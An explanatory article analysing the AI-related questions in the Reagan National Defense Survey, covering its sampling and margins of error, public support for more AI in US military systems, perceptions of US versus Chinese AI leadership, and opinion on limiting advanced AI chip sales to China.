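# AI questions in the Reagan National Defense Survey

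## How the survey is run and which AI questions each year asked

The Reagan National Defense Survey is a yearly opinion poll of about 2,500 American adults on the armed forces, defence spending, allies and adversaries. The Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation and Institute, a private organisation that supports Reagan's presidential library in California and runs a policy institute, has sponsored it since 2018. Some rounds also include questions about whether the US military should build more artificial intelligence into its systems, whether the United States or China leads in AI, and whether American companies should sell China the most advanced AI chips.

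The polling firms Beacon Research, on the Democratic side, and Shaw & Company Research, on the Republican side, conduct the survey together. Anderson, Shaw and Classen (2025), in *2025 Annual Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation & Institute National Defense Survey*, describe them as a bipartisan team and say the aim is to give politicians, policymakers and experts consistent and timely information about public opinion.

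The institute times the release of the results to the Reagan National Defense Forum, its December meeting in Simi Valley, California. The poll comes out each year just before senior officials, lawmakers and defence contractors arrive for the weekend, according to Breaking Defense's *Poll finds increasing support for international engagement, Golden Dome spending* (2025).

The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) lists fifteen members of the survey's advisory board. Ten hold posts at think tanks such as the American Enterprise Institute, the Center for a New American Security and the Hudson Institute. Members include Eric Fanning, who heads the Aerospace Industries Association, the trade body of aerospace and defence manufacturers, and Greg Little, a senior counselor at Palantir Technologies, which sells data and AI software to armed forces. Karl Rove, once a senior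 adviser to President George W. Bush, and Mac Thornberry, a former chair of the House Armed Services Committee, are also members. The institute does not explain on the survey page what part the board plays in choosing or wording questions.

Some of these people work for organisations with a stake in defence spending. The same page links to the material an outsider needs to check the work. The toplines give the exact wording of every question and the results for the whole sample. The crosstabs break the results down by party, age and other groups. There are also two memos and a slide deck.

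The toplines are the safest of these documents to cite. In the memo on the November 2025 wave (one round of the survey), Anderson and colleagues put confidence in the military's ability to win a war overseas at 71%. The toplines for that wave, the Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025), show 49% with a great deal of confidence and 29% with some, a total of 78%. The memo also gives 2024 as the date of a figure on NATO withdrawal that the toplines date to June 2025. One-point differences are usually harmless, because the pollsters round each percentage separately and a printed total can differ from the sum of its parts by one.

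### How the pollsters reach 2,500 people

For the November 2025 wave, for example, the pollsters interviewed 2,507 adults between October 23 and November 3, 984 by telephone and 1,523 online. Anderson and colleagues drew the telephone part as a probability sample, meaning that they selected people to call at random, and 51% of the calls were to mobile phones. They weighted the results by age and gender, race and region, and education to match Census Bureau figures. The online part came from a panel and is not a probability sample, so the pollsters used the telephone interviews to adjust it on key demographic and attitudinal variables. The Reagan Institute's *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025), the slide deck for the wave, describes the weights as slight.

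The 2023 and 2024 surveys had almost the same design as the 2025 survey, according to the Reagan Institute's slide decks, *2023 National Defense Survey* (2023) and *2024 National Defense Survey* (2024). The share of interviews done by telephone stayed between 38% and 40%, so a change in the mix of interviews is unlikely to have caused any shift in opinion from 2023 to 2025.

| Wave | Interviews | Adults | By telephone | Online |
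|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | October 27 – November 5 | 2,506 | 945 | 1,561 |
| November 2024 | November 8 – 14 | 2,510 | 1,008 | 1,502 |
| November 2025 | October 23 – November 3 | 2,507 | 984 | 1,523 |

The press releases followed within weeks. The Reagan Institute published *Support for increased U.S. defense spending and security assistance to allies* on November 30, 2023, *Reagan National Defense Survey Shows Strong, Growing Support for U.S. Leadership* on December 5, 2024, and *Reagan National Defense Survey Shows Record Public Support for Taiwan, Ukraine, NATO* on December 4, 2025.

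The pollsters randomly split respondents into two half-samples, A and B, of about 1,250 people each, to fit more questions into an interview of about 25 minutes. Some questions go to everyone, but most go to only one half. Every AI question in the November 2025 wave went to a half-sample, so each AI result is based on about 1,250 respondents, not the full 2,507.

### Margins of error

The margin of error is the range within which sampling chance alone could move a percentage, at 95% confidence. For a percentage *p* (written as a decimal) among *n* respondents, the textbook formula is:

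margin = 1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The margin is widest when *p* is 0.5, and pollsters usually quote the margin for that case. It is ±1.96 points with 2,507 respondents and ±2.77 with half as many. Anderson and colleagues publish the same margins, so theirs are those of a simple random sample. They do not account for weighting, for the clustered design of the telephone sample, or for the online panel, which supplied 61% of the interviews and to which the formula does not strictly apply. The true uncertainty is therefore somewhat larger. For example, if weighting and clustering raised the variance by a fifth, the half-sample margin would grow from ±2.8 to ±3.0.

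Figures for each party are much less precise. In November 2025, 31% of respondents called themselves Democrats, 35% Republicans and 31% independents. At those rates, a half-sample of 1,253 people would include about 389 Democrats, for a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25 / 389), or ±5.0 points, and about 439 Republicans, for a margin of ±4.7. The margin for the gap between the two parties is √(5.0² + 4.7²), or ±6.8 points, so a five-point difference between Democrats and Republicans on a question put to one half-sample could easily be chance.

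Smaller groups have larger margins of error. The pollsters also divide Republicans and Republican-leaning independents into supporters and non-supporters of Donald Trump's Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement. A half-sample includes about 136 non-supporters, which gives a margin of ±8.4 percentage points.

A change between two waves combines the sampling error of both:

margin on a change = 1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

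Here *p*₁ and *n*₁ belong to the earlier wave and *p*₂ and *n*₂ to the later one. The margin on the change between two half-samples is at most ±3.9 points, and it is ±3.4 for percentages near 25%. For one party within two half-samples, it is about ±7. For example, on a question unrelated to AI, the share of Americans who would encourage a friend or relative to join the military rose from 51% in November 2023 to 59% in November 2025. Even if only half the sample answered in each year, the margin on the change is ±3.9, so the eight-point rise is more than sampling noise.

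The survey's comparisons with China call for another version. Respondents say whether the United States has superiority in a field, whether China has it, or whether the two are about equal. Subtracting China's share from the American share gives the net US lead. Both shares come from the same people, and a person who gives one answer cannot give the other, so the error is larger than for a single percentage. With *a* for the American share and *b* for China's:

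margin on a net lead = 1.96 × √( [*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²] / *n* )

In November 2025, for instance, 43% of those asked said the United States had superior ground forces and 23% said China did, a net US lead of 20 points with a margin of error of ±4.4 points. When about 30% choose each country, the margin of error is ±4.3 points for the lead in one half-sample and ±6.1 points for a change in the lead between two waves.

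None of these formulas works when the same people answer two versions of a question one after the other. That comparison depends on how many people switched in each direction, which the toplines do not include.

Besides sampling error, the change of president is a reason for caution when comparing parties across years, because answers about what the military should do may partly reflect how respondents feel about who commands it. Between November 2023 and November 2025, the presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. Over the same period, the share of Democrats who thought the country was on the right track fell from 41% to 14%, while the share of Republicans who thought so rose from 10% to 69%, according to the Reagan Institute's slides.

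### Which AI questions each wave asked

The trend tables in the toplines list survey waves in November 2018, October 2019, February 2021, November 2021, November 2022 and each November since. The table below covers the AI questions in the Reagan Institute's November 2025 toplines and the most closely related questions, on chips, robotics, cyber capabilities and autonomous weapons. A letter shows which half-sample answered in November 2025. "Yes" means the trend tables give a result for an earlier wave, without showing which half answered. A dash means they give no result.

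| Question | Nov 2018 | Oct 2019 | Feb 2021 | Nov 2021 | Nov 2022 | Nov 2023 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2025 | Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the US the best in the world at AI? | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | B | ? |
| The same, for robotics | – | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | B | ? |
| The same, for semiconductors and computing chips | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | B | ? |
| US or Chinese superiority in AI | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | A | ? |
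| The same, for cyber capabilities | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | B | ? |
| The same, for autonomous drones and weapons | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | B | ? |
| More AI in military systems: good or bad idea? | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | B | ? |
| The same, after a statement about an advantage over China | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | B | ? |
| The same, after a statement about human oversight | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | B | ? |
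| Strict limits on selling advanced AI chips to China | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | A | ? |
| Chip trade policy: American sales abroad or holding back China's military AI | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | A | ? |

The three questions on AI in military systems appeared in 2023 and 2025 but not in 2024, so any trend rests on two data points two years apart. Two of the three are informed questions, in which respondents are given some information and then asked for an opinion "knowing this". The chip questions have no earlier results, so this survey can't show whether support for limiting chip sales has grown.

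Half-sample A answered the two questions on chip sales and trade policy and compared the United States with China in AI. Half-sample B answered the questions on military AI and on whether the United States is the best in the world at AI and at semiconductors and computing chips. Because no respondent in November 2025 answered questions on both chip sales and military AI, the crosstabs cannot show whether people who want chip limits also want more military AI.

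The table may be missing AI questions from the early waves. Its rows are based on the 2025 questionnaire, and the trend tables include earlier results only for questions the pollsters were still asking in 2025. If they asked a question once in 2018 or 2019 and later dropped it, it would not appear. The dashes before 2023 therefore apply only to the listed questions, and those waves could have included other questions about AI.

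The 2023 wave probably included at least one question about military spending on AI. According to *Peace Through Strength*, the Reagan Institute's web page introducing the surveys, that wave found support for more military spending on "cutting-edge technologies like artificial intelligence". The Reagan Institute (2023) also gave artificial intelligence its own section in the booklet on the 2023 wave. The 2025 toplines contain no question about such spending.

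### The 2026 wave and the summer survey

The pollsters ran the latest wave from November 4 to 12, 2026, just after the midterm elections, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Half of young Americans see Israel as an enemy*. The press was reporting results by December 3, when Newsradio WFLA Orlando's *Confidence In U.S. Military Declines Amid Iran Conflict* (2026) appeared. The Reagan Institute has posted toplines, crosstabs, memos and slides for this wave. Question marks in the last column of the table indicate AI questions that the pollsters may or may not have repeated. The newest AI figures given here are from November 2025, so the 2026 toplines are the first place to check for later ones.

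The institute also sponsors a poll in early summer, which is easy to confuse with the defence survey. The summer surveys, which began in 2023, cover broad foreign policy attitudes, while the surveys for the Forum go deeper into defence (Shaw, Anderson and Classen, 2026, *Results from the Reagan Institute Summer Survey*). The same pollsters write both, and the summer toplines, the Reagan Institute's *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026), have almost the same heading as those of the November 2025 defence survey. Readers can tell them apart by the interview dates and sample size. The summer 2026 poll interviewed 1,254 adults from May 26 to June 3. That is about half the size of the autumn sample, so the poll's full-sample margin of error is ±2.8 points, the same as for an autumn half-sample.

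Results from the summer polls also appear in the autumn toplines, as rows for June 2023, May 2024 and June 2025 in the trend tables on subjects such as Ukraine and NATO. None of the AI questions has a row for a summer poll.

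## Reading the results on AI in military systems

In November 2023 and November 2025, the survey's pollsters asked the same three questions, in the same order, about whether the US military should build more AI into its systems. Each time, respondents could answer that more AI was a good idea, that it was a bad idea, or that it was too soon to say.

The plain question comes first and asks about "more integration of AI into our military systems" without giving any other information. The other two are informed questions. Before answering the China question, respondents hear or read that military experts say AI can provide "a strategic advantage over China". Before answering the safeguards question, they hear or read that US policy on military AI "often requires safeguards", such as human oversight of AI systems, "especially in lethal situations".

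The Reagan Institute's toplines for November 2025 give the results for both waves:

| Question | Wave | Good idea | Bad idea | Too soon to say | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nov 2023 | 20% | 27% | 49% | 4% |
| Plain | Nov 2025 | 27% | 24% | 47% | 2% |
| China | Nov 2023 | 29% | 19% | 47% | 5% |
| China | Nov 2025 | 38% | 20% | 39% | 2% |
| Safeguards | Nov 2023 | 28% | 21% | 47% | 4% |
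| Safeguards | Nov 2025 | 39% | 21% | 38% | 3% |

The 27% is the figure to cite for what Americans thought of military AI in November 2025. The 38% and 39% are also correct, but a citation of them needs to include what respondents had just been told. None of the six results shows a majority for or against more AI.

"Integration" could mean software that schedules aircraft repairs or software that picks targets, and the question does not distinguish between them. Someone who likes the first use and dislikes the second has no obvious answer except "too soon to say", so the respondents who chose it probably include people with firm but mixed views as well as undecided people.

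Neither the pollsters' memo and slides for 2025 nor the slides and booklet for 2023 break these questions down by party. The party figures are in the crosstabs, where a gap of less than about six points between Democrats and Republicans on the plain question could easily be due to chance.

### Testing the rise from 20% to 27%

The share answering "good idea" to the plain question rose by seven points in two years. About 1,252 people answered in 2023 and about 1,253 in 2025, so the margin of error on the change is:

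1.96 × √( 0.20 × 0.80 / 1,252 + 0.27 × 0.73 / 1,253 ) = 0.033, or ±3.3 points

The seven-point rise is more than twice that. Chance alone could plausibly explain it only if weighting and the online panel multiplied the variance by about four and a half. Rounding doesn't make chance a plausible explanation either, because the rise would still be six points if the true figures were 20.5% and 26.5%.

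The other answers changed less. "Bad idea" fell by three points, with a margin of ±3.4, and "too soon to say" fell by two, with a margin of ±3.9, so either change could be noise. The results are therefore good evidence that support grew, but not that opposition shrank.

In 2023, opponents of military AI led supporters by seven points, with a margin of error of ±3.8, so more Americans were against it than in favour. In 2025, supporters led by three points, which is within the margin of ±4.0, so the data don't establish that more Americans now favour military AI than oppose it. The ten-point swing towards support between the two surveys is, however, larger than its margin of ±5.5.

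These tests only account for sampling error. They can't show why opinion moved, or whether something else in the questionnaire affected the answers. The latter is a concern here because in 2023 two other questions on military AI came just before the plain one.

### The 2023 questions on AI spending

Those two questions are the source of the institute's line that Americans support more military spending on technologies "like artificial intelligence". According to the Reagan Institute's slides for 2023, respondents were first told that the military "spends roughly 1% of its budget on artificial intelligence", and then asked whether, "knowing this", they favoured or opposed increasing military spending on AI. Overall, 52% were in favour and 32% were opposed. The institute's booklet on that wave, *Reagan National Defense Survey* (2023), reports majorities in favour in each party but gives no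 source for the 1% figure.

The pollsters then presented arguments on both sides and asked about spending again. The arguments were that AI could make soldiers safer and improve decisions, but that it raised ethical concerns and "could lead to unpredictable consequences". The result was again 52% to 32%.

The totals show that the two-sided statement produced no net movement. They don't show that 52% "maintained their support", as the institute says in its booklet, because the totals would be identical if 5% of respondents had switched from favour to oppose and another 5% had switched the other way.

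In the same wave, 52% wanted to spend more on military AI, but only 20% thought more of it was a good idea. The wording probably explains much of the gap. The spending questions offered only "favor" and "oppose", and about 16% of respondents chose neither. The question about whether more military AI was a good idea also offered "too soon to say", which 49% chose. Many of those people could reasonably favour spending, for instance on research and testing, before deciding whether the military should use the results more widely. The 1% figure may also have made current spending sound small. The institute's statement accurately describes the answers to the spending question, but it is not evidence that most Americans wanted more AI in military systems.

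The spending questions also make the trend harder to interpret. The slides number them 45 and 46, just before the plain question at 47. If the same half-sample answered all three, respondents in 2023 had just heard about ethical concerns and unpredictable consequences when they gave what the slides call their "initial reaction". The 2025 survey had no spending questions, and the half-sample rated how good the United States is at satellites, robotics, AI and computer chips before answering the plain question.

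Some of the seven-point rise could come from the change in what respondents heard beforehand. That change could also have lowered support in 2025, since the 2023 respondents had heard arguments for military AI as well. It isn't possible to tell which from the data. A careful writer would say that support was seven points higher in 2025, without attributing the whole difference to people changing their minds.

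If the pollsters repeated the questions in November 2026, two other changes would affect how to read the results. The Reagan Institute reported that the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the military fell to its lowest level since the survey began, which could make people warier of giving the military new technology. The Jerusalem Post reported that the share naming China as the greatest threat to the United States fell from 48% to 36%, which could weaken an argument based on gaining an advantage over China.

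### What the rise from 27% to 38% can show

In November 2025, 27% answered "good idea" to the plain question and 38% did so on the China question. The same people gave both sets of answers. If *u* is the share who moved to "good idea" and *d* is the share who moved away from it, the formula is:

margin on a change within one group = 1.96 × √( [*u* + *d* − (*u* − *d*)²] / *n* )

The toplines don't include *u* or *d*, but the difference between them must be 11 points, which is enough to set limits on the margin of error. If nobody moved away from "good idea", the margin is ±1.7 points. At the other extreme, if everyone who had said "good idea" abandoned it and a different 38% took it up, the margin is ±4.4 points. The 11-point rise is well outside both margins, so more people really did answer "good idea" the second time.

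The survey doesn't measure how much of the 11-point jump the China statement caused, because it had no control group of people who answered twice without hearing the statement. Some people may have changed their answers simply because the pollsters asked again and they had a little longer to think. Others may have taken "knowing this" as a hint about which answer the pollsters expected. The statement is still the most likely reason for most of the jump.

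The safeguards question is harder to interpret because everyone who answered it had already heard the China statement. Support went from 38% to 39%. The promise of human oversight may persuade almost nobody, or it may persuade the same people the China statement had already persuaded. Some people may also have repeated their previous answer to be consistent. If the safeguards statement had come first, it might have produced most of the rise, and the China statement might have seemed to have no effect.

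The pollsters have described the result in two ways. In their memo, *Results from the 2025 Annual Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation & Institute*, Anderson, Shaw and Classen (2025) write that opinions "do not change" when respondents learn of the safeguards. But a slide in the Reagan Institute's deck is titled "Advantage over China and human safeguards increase Americans' support of military integration of AI". The memo is closer to the data, if "do not change" means that the totals stayed about the same. The slide places the two results side by side, which makes them look like separate tests of two arguments. Support was 11 points above its initial level after the China statement and 12 points above it after both the statement and the safeguards.

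The two waves also differ in where the extra support came from:

| Change from the plain question to the China question | Good idea | Bad idea | Too soon to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | +9 | −8 | −2 |
| Nov 2025 | +11 | −4 | −8 |

The net shift toward "good idea" in 2023 came almost entirely from a drop in "bad idea" answers, and the share saying "too soon to say" barely shrank. In 2025 that undecided share shrank a good deal and accounted for most of the shift. These net figures don't track individuals, so some opponents may have moved to "too soon to say" while undecided people moved to "good idea".

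However, the overall response to the China statement hardly changed. The statement raised support by nine points in 2023 and 11 in 2025, and the margin of error on the difference is ±2.3 points even if as few people as possible switched their answers. Support on the China question grew from 29% to 38% mainly because more people started out in favour. There is no good evidence that Americans became more receptive to the argument.

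### What a randomised version would need

The pollsters could separate the effects of the two statements by dividing respondents at random into four groups. One group would hear the question alone, one would also hear the China statement, one the safeguards statement, and one both. Each person would answer once. Because the groups would be random, any difference between them larger than the margin of error could be credited to the statements.

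Smaller groups make comparisons less precise. Splitting the full sample of 2,507 into four groups gives about 627 people per group and a margin of about ±5 points on the difference between any two groups. Splitting one half-sample the same way gives about 313 people per group and a margin of ±7.3 points. An 11-point effect would probably be detectable with either split, but a three-point effect probably would not.

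A simpler test would use the survey's existing half-samples. Half-sample A could answer the plain question while half-sample B answered the China question. The margin of error on the difference would be ±3.6 points, and the pollsters would need no extra interviews. This design would test only one statement in each wave.

Informed questions are arguably useful even without randomisation. Nearly half of Americans think it is too soon to judge military AI, so their current answers are a poor guide to what they would think after a public debate, in which politicians and officials would make arguments very like these two. The results suggest that one sentence can shift opinion by about ten points. In the same wave, concern about relying on China for rare earth minerals rose only from 80% to 84% when respondents learned that China supplies nearly 70% of US imports of them, although that concern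 had less room to rise.

Both AI statements favour the same side. A real debate would include warnings about errors, escalation or loss of control, and the survey has no question in which respondents hear only those warnings. The closest is the two-sided spending question from 2023, where support didn't move at all. That was a different question with different answer options, so it does not prove that opposing arguments cancel out. It is a reason to treat 38% and 39% as support after hearing one side rather than as a forecast of where opinion will settle.

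### Checking the safeguards statement against Pentagon policy

The safeguards statement counts as information only if it is true. The main policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The January 2023 version, in force when the pollsters first asked the question, requires that such weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

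The directive does not ban weapons that select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and it does not require a person to approve each strike. The "appropriate" level of judgement depends on the weapon and the situation.

The survey's statement is therefore broadly fair to the 2023 policy, partly because it includes the word "often". But a respondent could easily conclude that a human always makes the final decision to kill, which is more than the directive guarantees. Anderson and colleagues' memo summarizes the policy in stronger terms than the question did. In the memo, policy "already involves safeguards" and human decision-makers retain "authority", whereas respondents heard "often requires" and "oversight". Anyone citing this result should use the question's wording.

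The pollsters used the same sentence in both waves, which helps measure a trend, but the sentence could become inaccurate if the policy changes. For later waves, it is worth checking which version of the directive was in force on the interview dates.

### Why other polls seem to disagree

Poll questions about killing get very different results from questions about military systems in general. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,200 adults from March 6 to 8 for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for safeguards on AI. About 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI. On another question, 57% disagreed that AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a human life, including 46% who disagreed strongly.

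These results are consistent with the Reagan survey, where only 24% called more military AI a bad idea, because someone can want the military to use much more AI and still want a person to decide when to kill.

| Poll | Subject | Answers offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan Institute, Nov 2025 | More AI in military systems | Good idea, bad idea, too soon to say | 27% good, 24% bad, 47% too soon |
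| Reagan Institute, Nov 2023 | More military spending on AI, after the 1% figure | Favor, oppose | 52% favor, 32% oppose |
| ARI, March 2026 | Human judgement in decisions about lethal force | Agree, disagree, not sure | 75% agree, 11% disagree |
| ARI, March 2026 | AI weapons deciding on their own to take a life | Agree, disagree, not sure | 29% agree, 57% disagree |

Wording affects answers even within one poll. The two ARI questions are about nearly the same thing, yet 75% of respondents favored human control on one and 57% on the other. The shares who agreed on each question add up to 104%, so at least 4% of respondents agreed both that lethal decisions should involve human judgement and that AI weapons should sometimes be allowed to decide alone.

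Part of the reason may be that some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. Agreeing meant supporting human control on the first question but opposing it on the second. The second question also asked whether AI weapons should "ever" decide alone, so someone who could imagine one exception, such as shooting down incoming missiles, might consistently agree with both.

The answer options also make a large difference. In the ARI poll, 14% chose "not sure" on each question, while in the Reagan survey, 47% chose "too soon to say" on the plain question. Americans may well find it easier to judge AI weapons that kill on their own than AI in military systems generally, but a middle answer is also much easier to choose when it expresses a respectable opinion than when it admits ignorance.

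Support rose by only one point after the safeguards statement, which is surprising if about three quarters of Americans want human judgement in lethal decisions. Perhaps most people already assumed that humans were in charge, or found "often requires" too weak a promise. Or the China statement may already have persuaded the people whom the safeguards statement would otherwise have persuaded. The randomised version with four groups would help to decide between these explanations.

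## Reading the results on competition with China in AI and chips

The survey has two questions about how the United States is doing in AI, and their results are easy to confuse. One asks whether the country is the best in the world at "developing and producing" AI, one of the best, or not among the best. The other asks whether the United States or China has superiority in AI, if either does.

The Reagan Institute's toplines for November 2025 give these results for the first question:

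| Wave | Best in the world | One of the best | Not among the best | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2021 | 17% | 51% | 18% | 14% |
| Nov 2023 | 16% | 52% | 20% | 12% |
| Nov 2024 | 24% | 54% | 15% | 7% |
| Nov 2025 | 24% | 52% | 18% | 6% |

And these for the second:

| Wave | US has superiority | About equal | China has superiority | Don't know | Net US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | 26% | 30% | 29% | 15% | −3 |
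| Nov 2024 | 34% | 32% | 25% | 10% | +9 |
| Nov 2025 | 30% | 33% | 29% | 8% | +1 |

In November 2025, 76% of one half of the sample called the United States the best or one of the best at AI, while 30% of the other half said it was ahead of China. These results are consistent, because someone who thinks China is level or slightly ahead can still call the United States one of the best.

Anderson and colleagues report the 76% as a rating of the US military, but the question was about the country as a whole, so the answers also cover companies and universities. Citations of the figure should use "the United States", not "the US military".

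The share answering "best in the world" didn't grow between February 2021 and November 2023, even though the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time. It then rose eight points in a year. If half the sample answered each time, the margin of error on that rise is ±3.1 points, so the rise is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### Working out the net US lead

Subtracting China's share from the American share gives a net US lead of −3 points in 2023, +9 in 2024 and +1 in 2025. Each figure has a margin of error of a little over four points, so only the 2024 lead is clearly different from zero.

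The lead fell by eight points between 2024 and 2025. Assuming again that half the sample answered in each wave, the margin on that change is:

1.96 × √( [0.59 − 0.09²] / 1,255 + [0.59 − 0.01²] / 1,253 ) = 0.060, or ±6.0 points

The gap between the share of Americans who see the United States as ahead and the share who see China as ahead narrowed by more than its margin of error. The change in each share is less certain. The US share fell by four points, with a margin of ±3.6, and China's rose by four, with a margin of ±3.5. Weighting and the online panel probably make the true margins slightly wider, so both changes could fall within them. It is safer to say that the gap narrowed than that fewer Americans see the United States as ahead.

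The pollsters also rounded each percentage, so the real fall could be anywhere from six to ten points. And because they asked about ten fields, a large shift in at least one of them was more likely to appear by chance. If opinion had not changed and the fields varied independently, at least one would show a shift this far outside its margin about one time in twelve. This matters less to someone who was interested in AI from the start than to someone who picked it out because it had moved most.

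The trend also depends on the baseline year. Reporting only the fall in the net lead since 2024 means comparing 2025 with the highest of the three results. From 2023 to 2025, the net lead rose by four points, with a margin of ±5.9, so there is no clear change over the two years.

The survey doesn't show why the lead shrank. Possible reasons include the change of president and the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 drew heavy American press coverage in January 2025 because it performed close to leading American models at a low reported cost.

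Over the same year, the share calling the United States the best in the world at AI stayed at 24%. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the four-point fall on the other question, because the difference between the two changes is within the margin of error of about ±5 points.

### How AI compares with other fields

Americans see a much larger US lead in most military fields than in AI:

| Field, Nov 2025 | US has superiority | About equal | China has superiority | Net US lead | Margin of error on the lead |
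|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall military strength | 55% | 29% | 12% | +43 | ±2.7 |
| Autonomous drones and weapons | 40% | 35% | 18% | +22 | ±4.0 |
| Artificial intelligence | 30% | 33% | 29% | +1 | ±4.3 |
| Cyber capabilities | 27% | 35% | 32% | −5 | ±4.2 |

The perceived US lead over China in AI is one point, which is too small to support the Reagan Institute's slide title "US seen as superior to China on all measures except for cyber capabilities". Since 2024, the net lead has grown in only five of the ten fields, although another slide says Americans think the United States "gained ground on most measures". Only the gains in overall military strength and ground forces were larger than their margins of error, and AI had the biggest fall.

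The 21-point difference between AI and autonomous weapons seems odd, because weapons that "can operate without human guidance" depend on AI. Different people answered the two questions, but the difference is too large for that to explain it, with a margin of error of only ±5.9 points. Perhaps "weapons" makes people think of American military power, while "artificial intelligence" makes them think of chatbots, companies and research. The question didn't define "artificial intelligence" or specify military or civilian uses.

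All of these figures measure perceptions, so they can't show which country has better AI. Most respondents have probably never compared an American system with a Chinese one. The 2025 result shows that Americans see the two countries as level in AI, not that the US has lost its lead.

### Checking the result against a Pew poll

Results were much gloomier in a poll from the following summer. Pew Research Center (2026) asked US adults which country is more advanced "when it comes to developing artificial intelligence". 12% chose the United States, 36% chose China, 18% said the two were about equally advanced, and 33% were not sure. The net US lead is therefore −24.

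Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and four times as many people chose it as said "don't know" in the Reagan survey. This can't fully explain why the results differ, because even if every unsure person in the Pew poll had picked another answer, China's share would still have been at least 36%, compared with 29% in the Reagan survey.

The rest of the difference could come from timing or wording. Pew interviewed people from June 22 to 28, 2026, about eight months after the Reagan survey. It asked about "developing" AI, while the Reagan survey asked about "superiority". The Reagan survey also asked the people who rated AI to rate overall military strength, ground forces and space forces, which may remind people of American strengths. The best test of the two explanations would be the Reagan question in November 2026, if the pollsters repeated it, because a large drop on identical wording would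 suggest that opinion had changed.

The Pew results also differ by party and sex. Seth (2026), in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*, reports that 43% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans put China ahead, while 9% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans put the United States ahead. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think China is the leader in developing AI* (2026) reports that 31% of men said China and 18% said the United States, compared with 41% and 7% of women.

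The Reagan pollsters' memo and slides don't break down either AI question by party. Pew's party split suggests that Republicans are more optimistic about America's position, at least under a Republican president, but it is no substitute for checking the Reagan survey's crosstabs.

Both polls suggest that Americans do not see a clear US lead. The results differ on whether they see a tie or a Chinese lead, so anyone citing one poll should give its date and question wording.

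### The two questions on chip sales

In November 2025, half-sample A answered two questions about selling chips abroad. The first was whether they supported or opposed strict government limits on American sales of "the most advanced" AI chips to China. Sixty-five percent supported the limits (40% strongly) and 31% opposed them (15% strongly). The slides show 30% opposition, probably from adding two rounded figures of 15%, so the toplines' 31% is the one to cite.

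Even allowing for the margin of error of ±2.6 points, a majority clearly supported limits, but what they wanted in practice is less clear. The government was already restricting such sales, and the question didn't ask whether the existing limits were too strict or too loose. Anderson and colleagues nevertheless see an "appetite for tightening control" in the results. The question also covered only "the most advanced" chips and didn't name any, so someone could support strict limits on those and still be happy for China to buy the next best.

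The memo also links support for limits to the belief that China has nearly caught up. This link is plausible, but the published results don't show whether it exists. Half-sample A answered both the chip questions and the question on superiority in AI, so the pollsters could check whether people who see China as level or ahead are more likely to support limits.

The second question asked which should be the higher priority in US trade policy for semiconductors. Fifty-five percent chose "preventing China's military from developing advanced AI", 36% chose "ensuring American companies can sell their technology in other countries", and 10% didn't know. The pollsters varied the order of the two options.

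### For and against a forced choice

There is a good case for making people choose between goals, because most people can support both when a poll asks about each separately, and that doesn't help an official who has to give one up. At least one respondent in ten supported strict limits on chip sales but did not put stopping China's military first on the next question, which a poll with only the first question would not have shown.

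These two options are not evenly matched. One mentions China's military, which most Americans would find threatening. The other describes ordinary business, without explaining why foreign sales might matter to the country. The option about China's military also suggests that limits would prevent it from developing AI, when they might only slow it down.

The options don't always conflict. "Other countries" includes allies such as Japan and Germany, and selling chips to them doesn't necessarily help China's military. A respondent who wants to sell to allies but not to China has to guess which answer fits.

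The question's most important omission is the debate about security. Supporters of chip sales say the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, and that a ban would push China to build its own industry faster. They see selling chips as a way to stay ahead of China, but the question gives respondents no way to express that view. Opponents reply that the chips would help China build better AI in the meantime and could benefit its military.

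The 55% is therefore decent evidence that Americans rank security above exports when China's military is the security concern, but weak evidence on whether they think chip sales help or harm US security. To find out, the pollsters could give a random half of respondents the existing options and the other half a choice between withholding the best chips from China and selling them to keep China dependent.

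Earlier questions may also have affected the answers. Just before the chip questions, the same people answered one about companies whose products are "important to national security, like semiconductors", which could have made them think about security. Some who had just supported limits may also have picked the security option to be consistent.

### What happens with other wording

Other polls show how much depends on what stands on each side of the choice:

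| Poll | Question | For restricting sales | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan Institute, Nov 2025 | Strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China | 65% | 31% |
| Reagan Institute, Nov 2025 | Stop China's military developing advanced AI, or ensure American sales abroad | 55% | 36% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Restrict advanced chip sales when national security requires it, or maximise exports | 64% | 25% |
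| Reagan Institute, summer 2026 | Ease technology restrictions in exchange for rare earths and farm purchases | 44% | 48% |

The third result comes from the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), an online survey of 1,023 likely voters. The wording accounts for much of its apparent agreement with the Reagan results. It is hard to object to a restriction "when national security requires it", since the phrase presupposes that the restriction is necessary.

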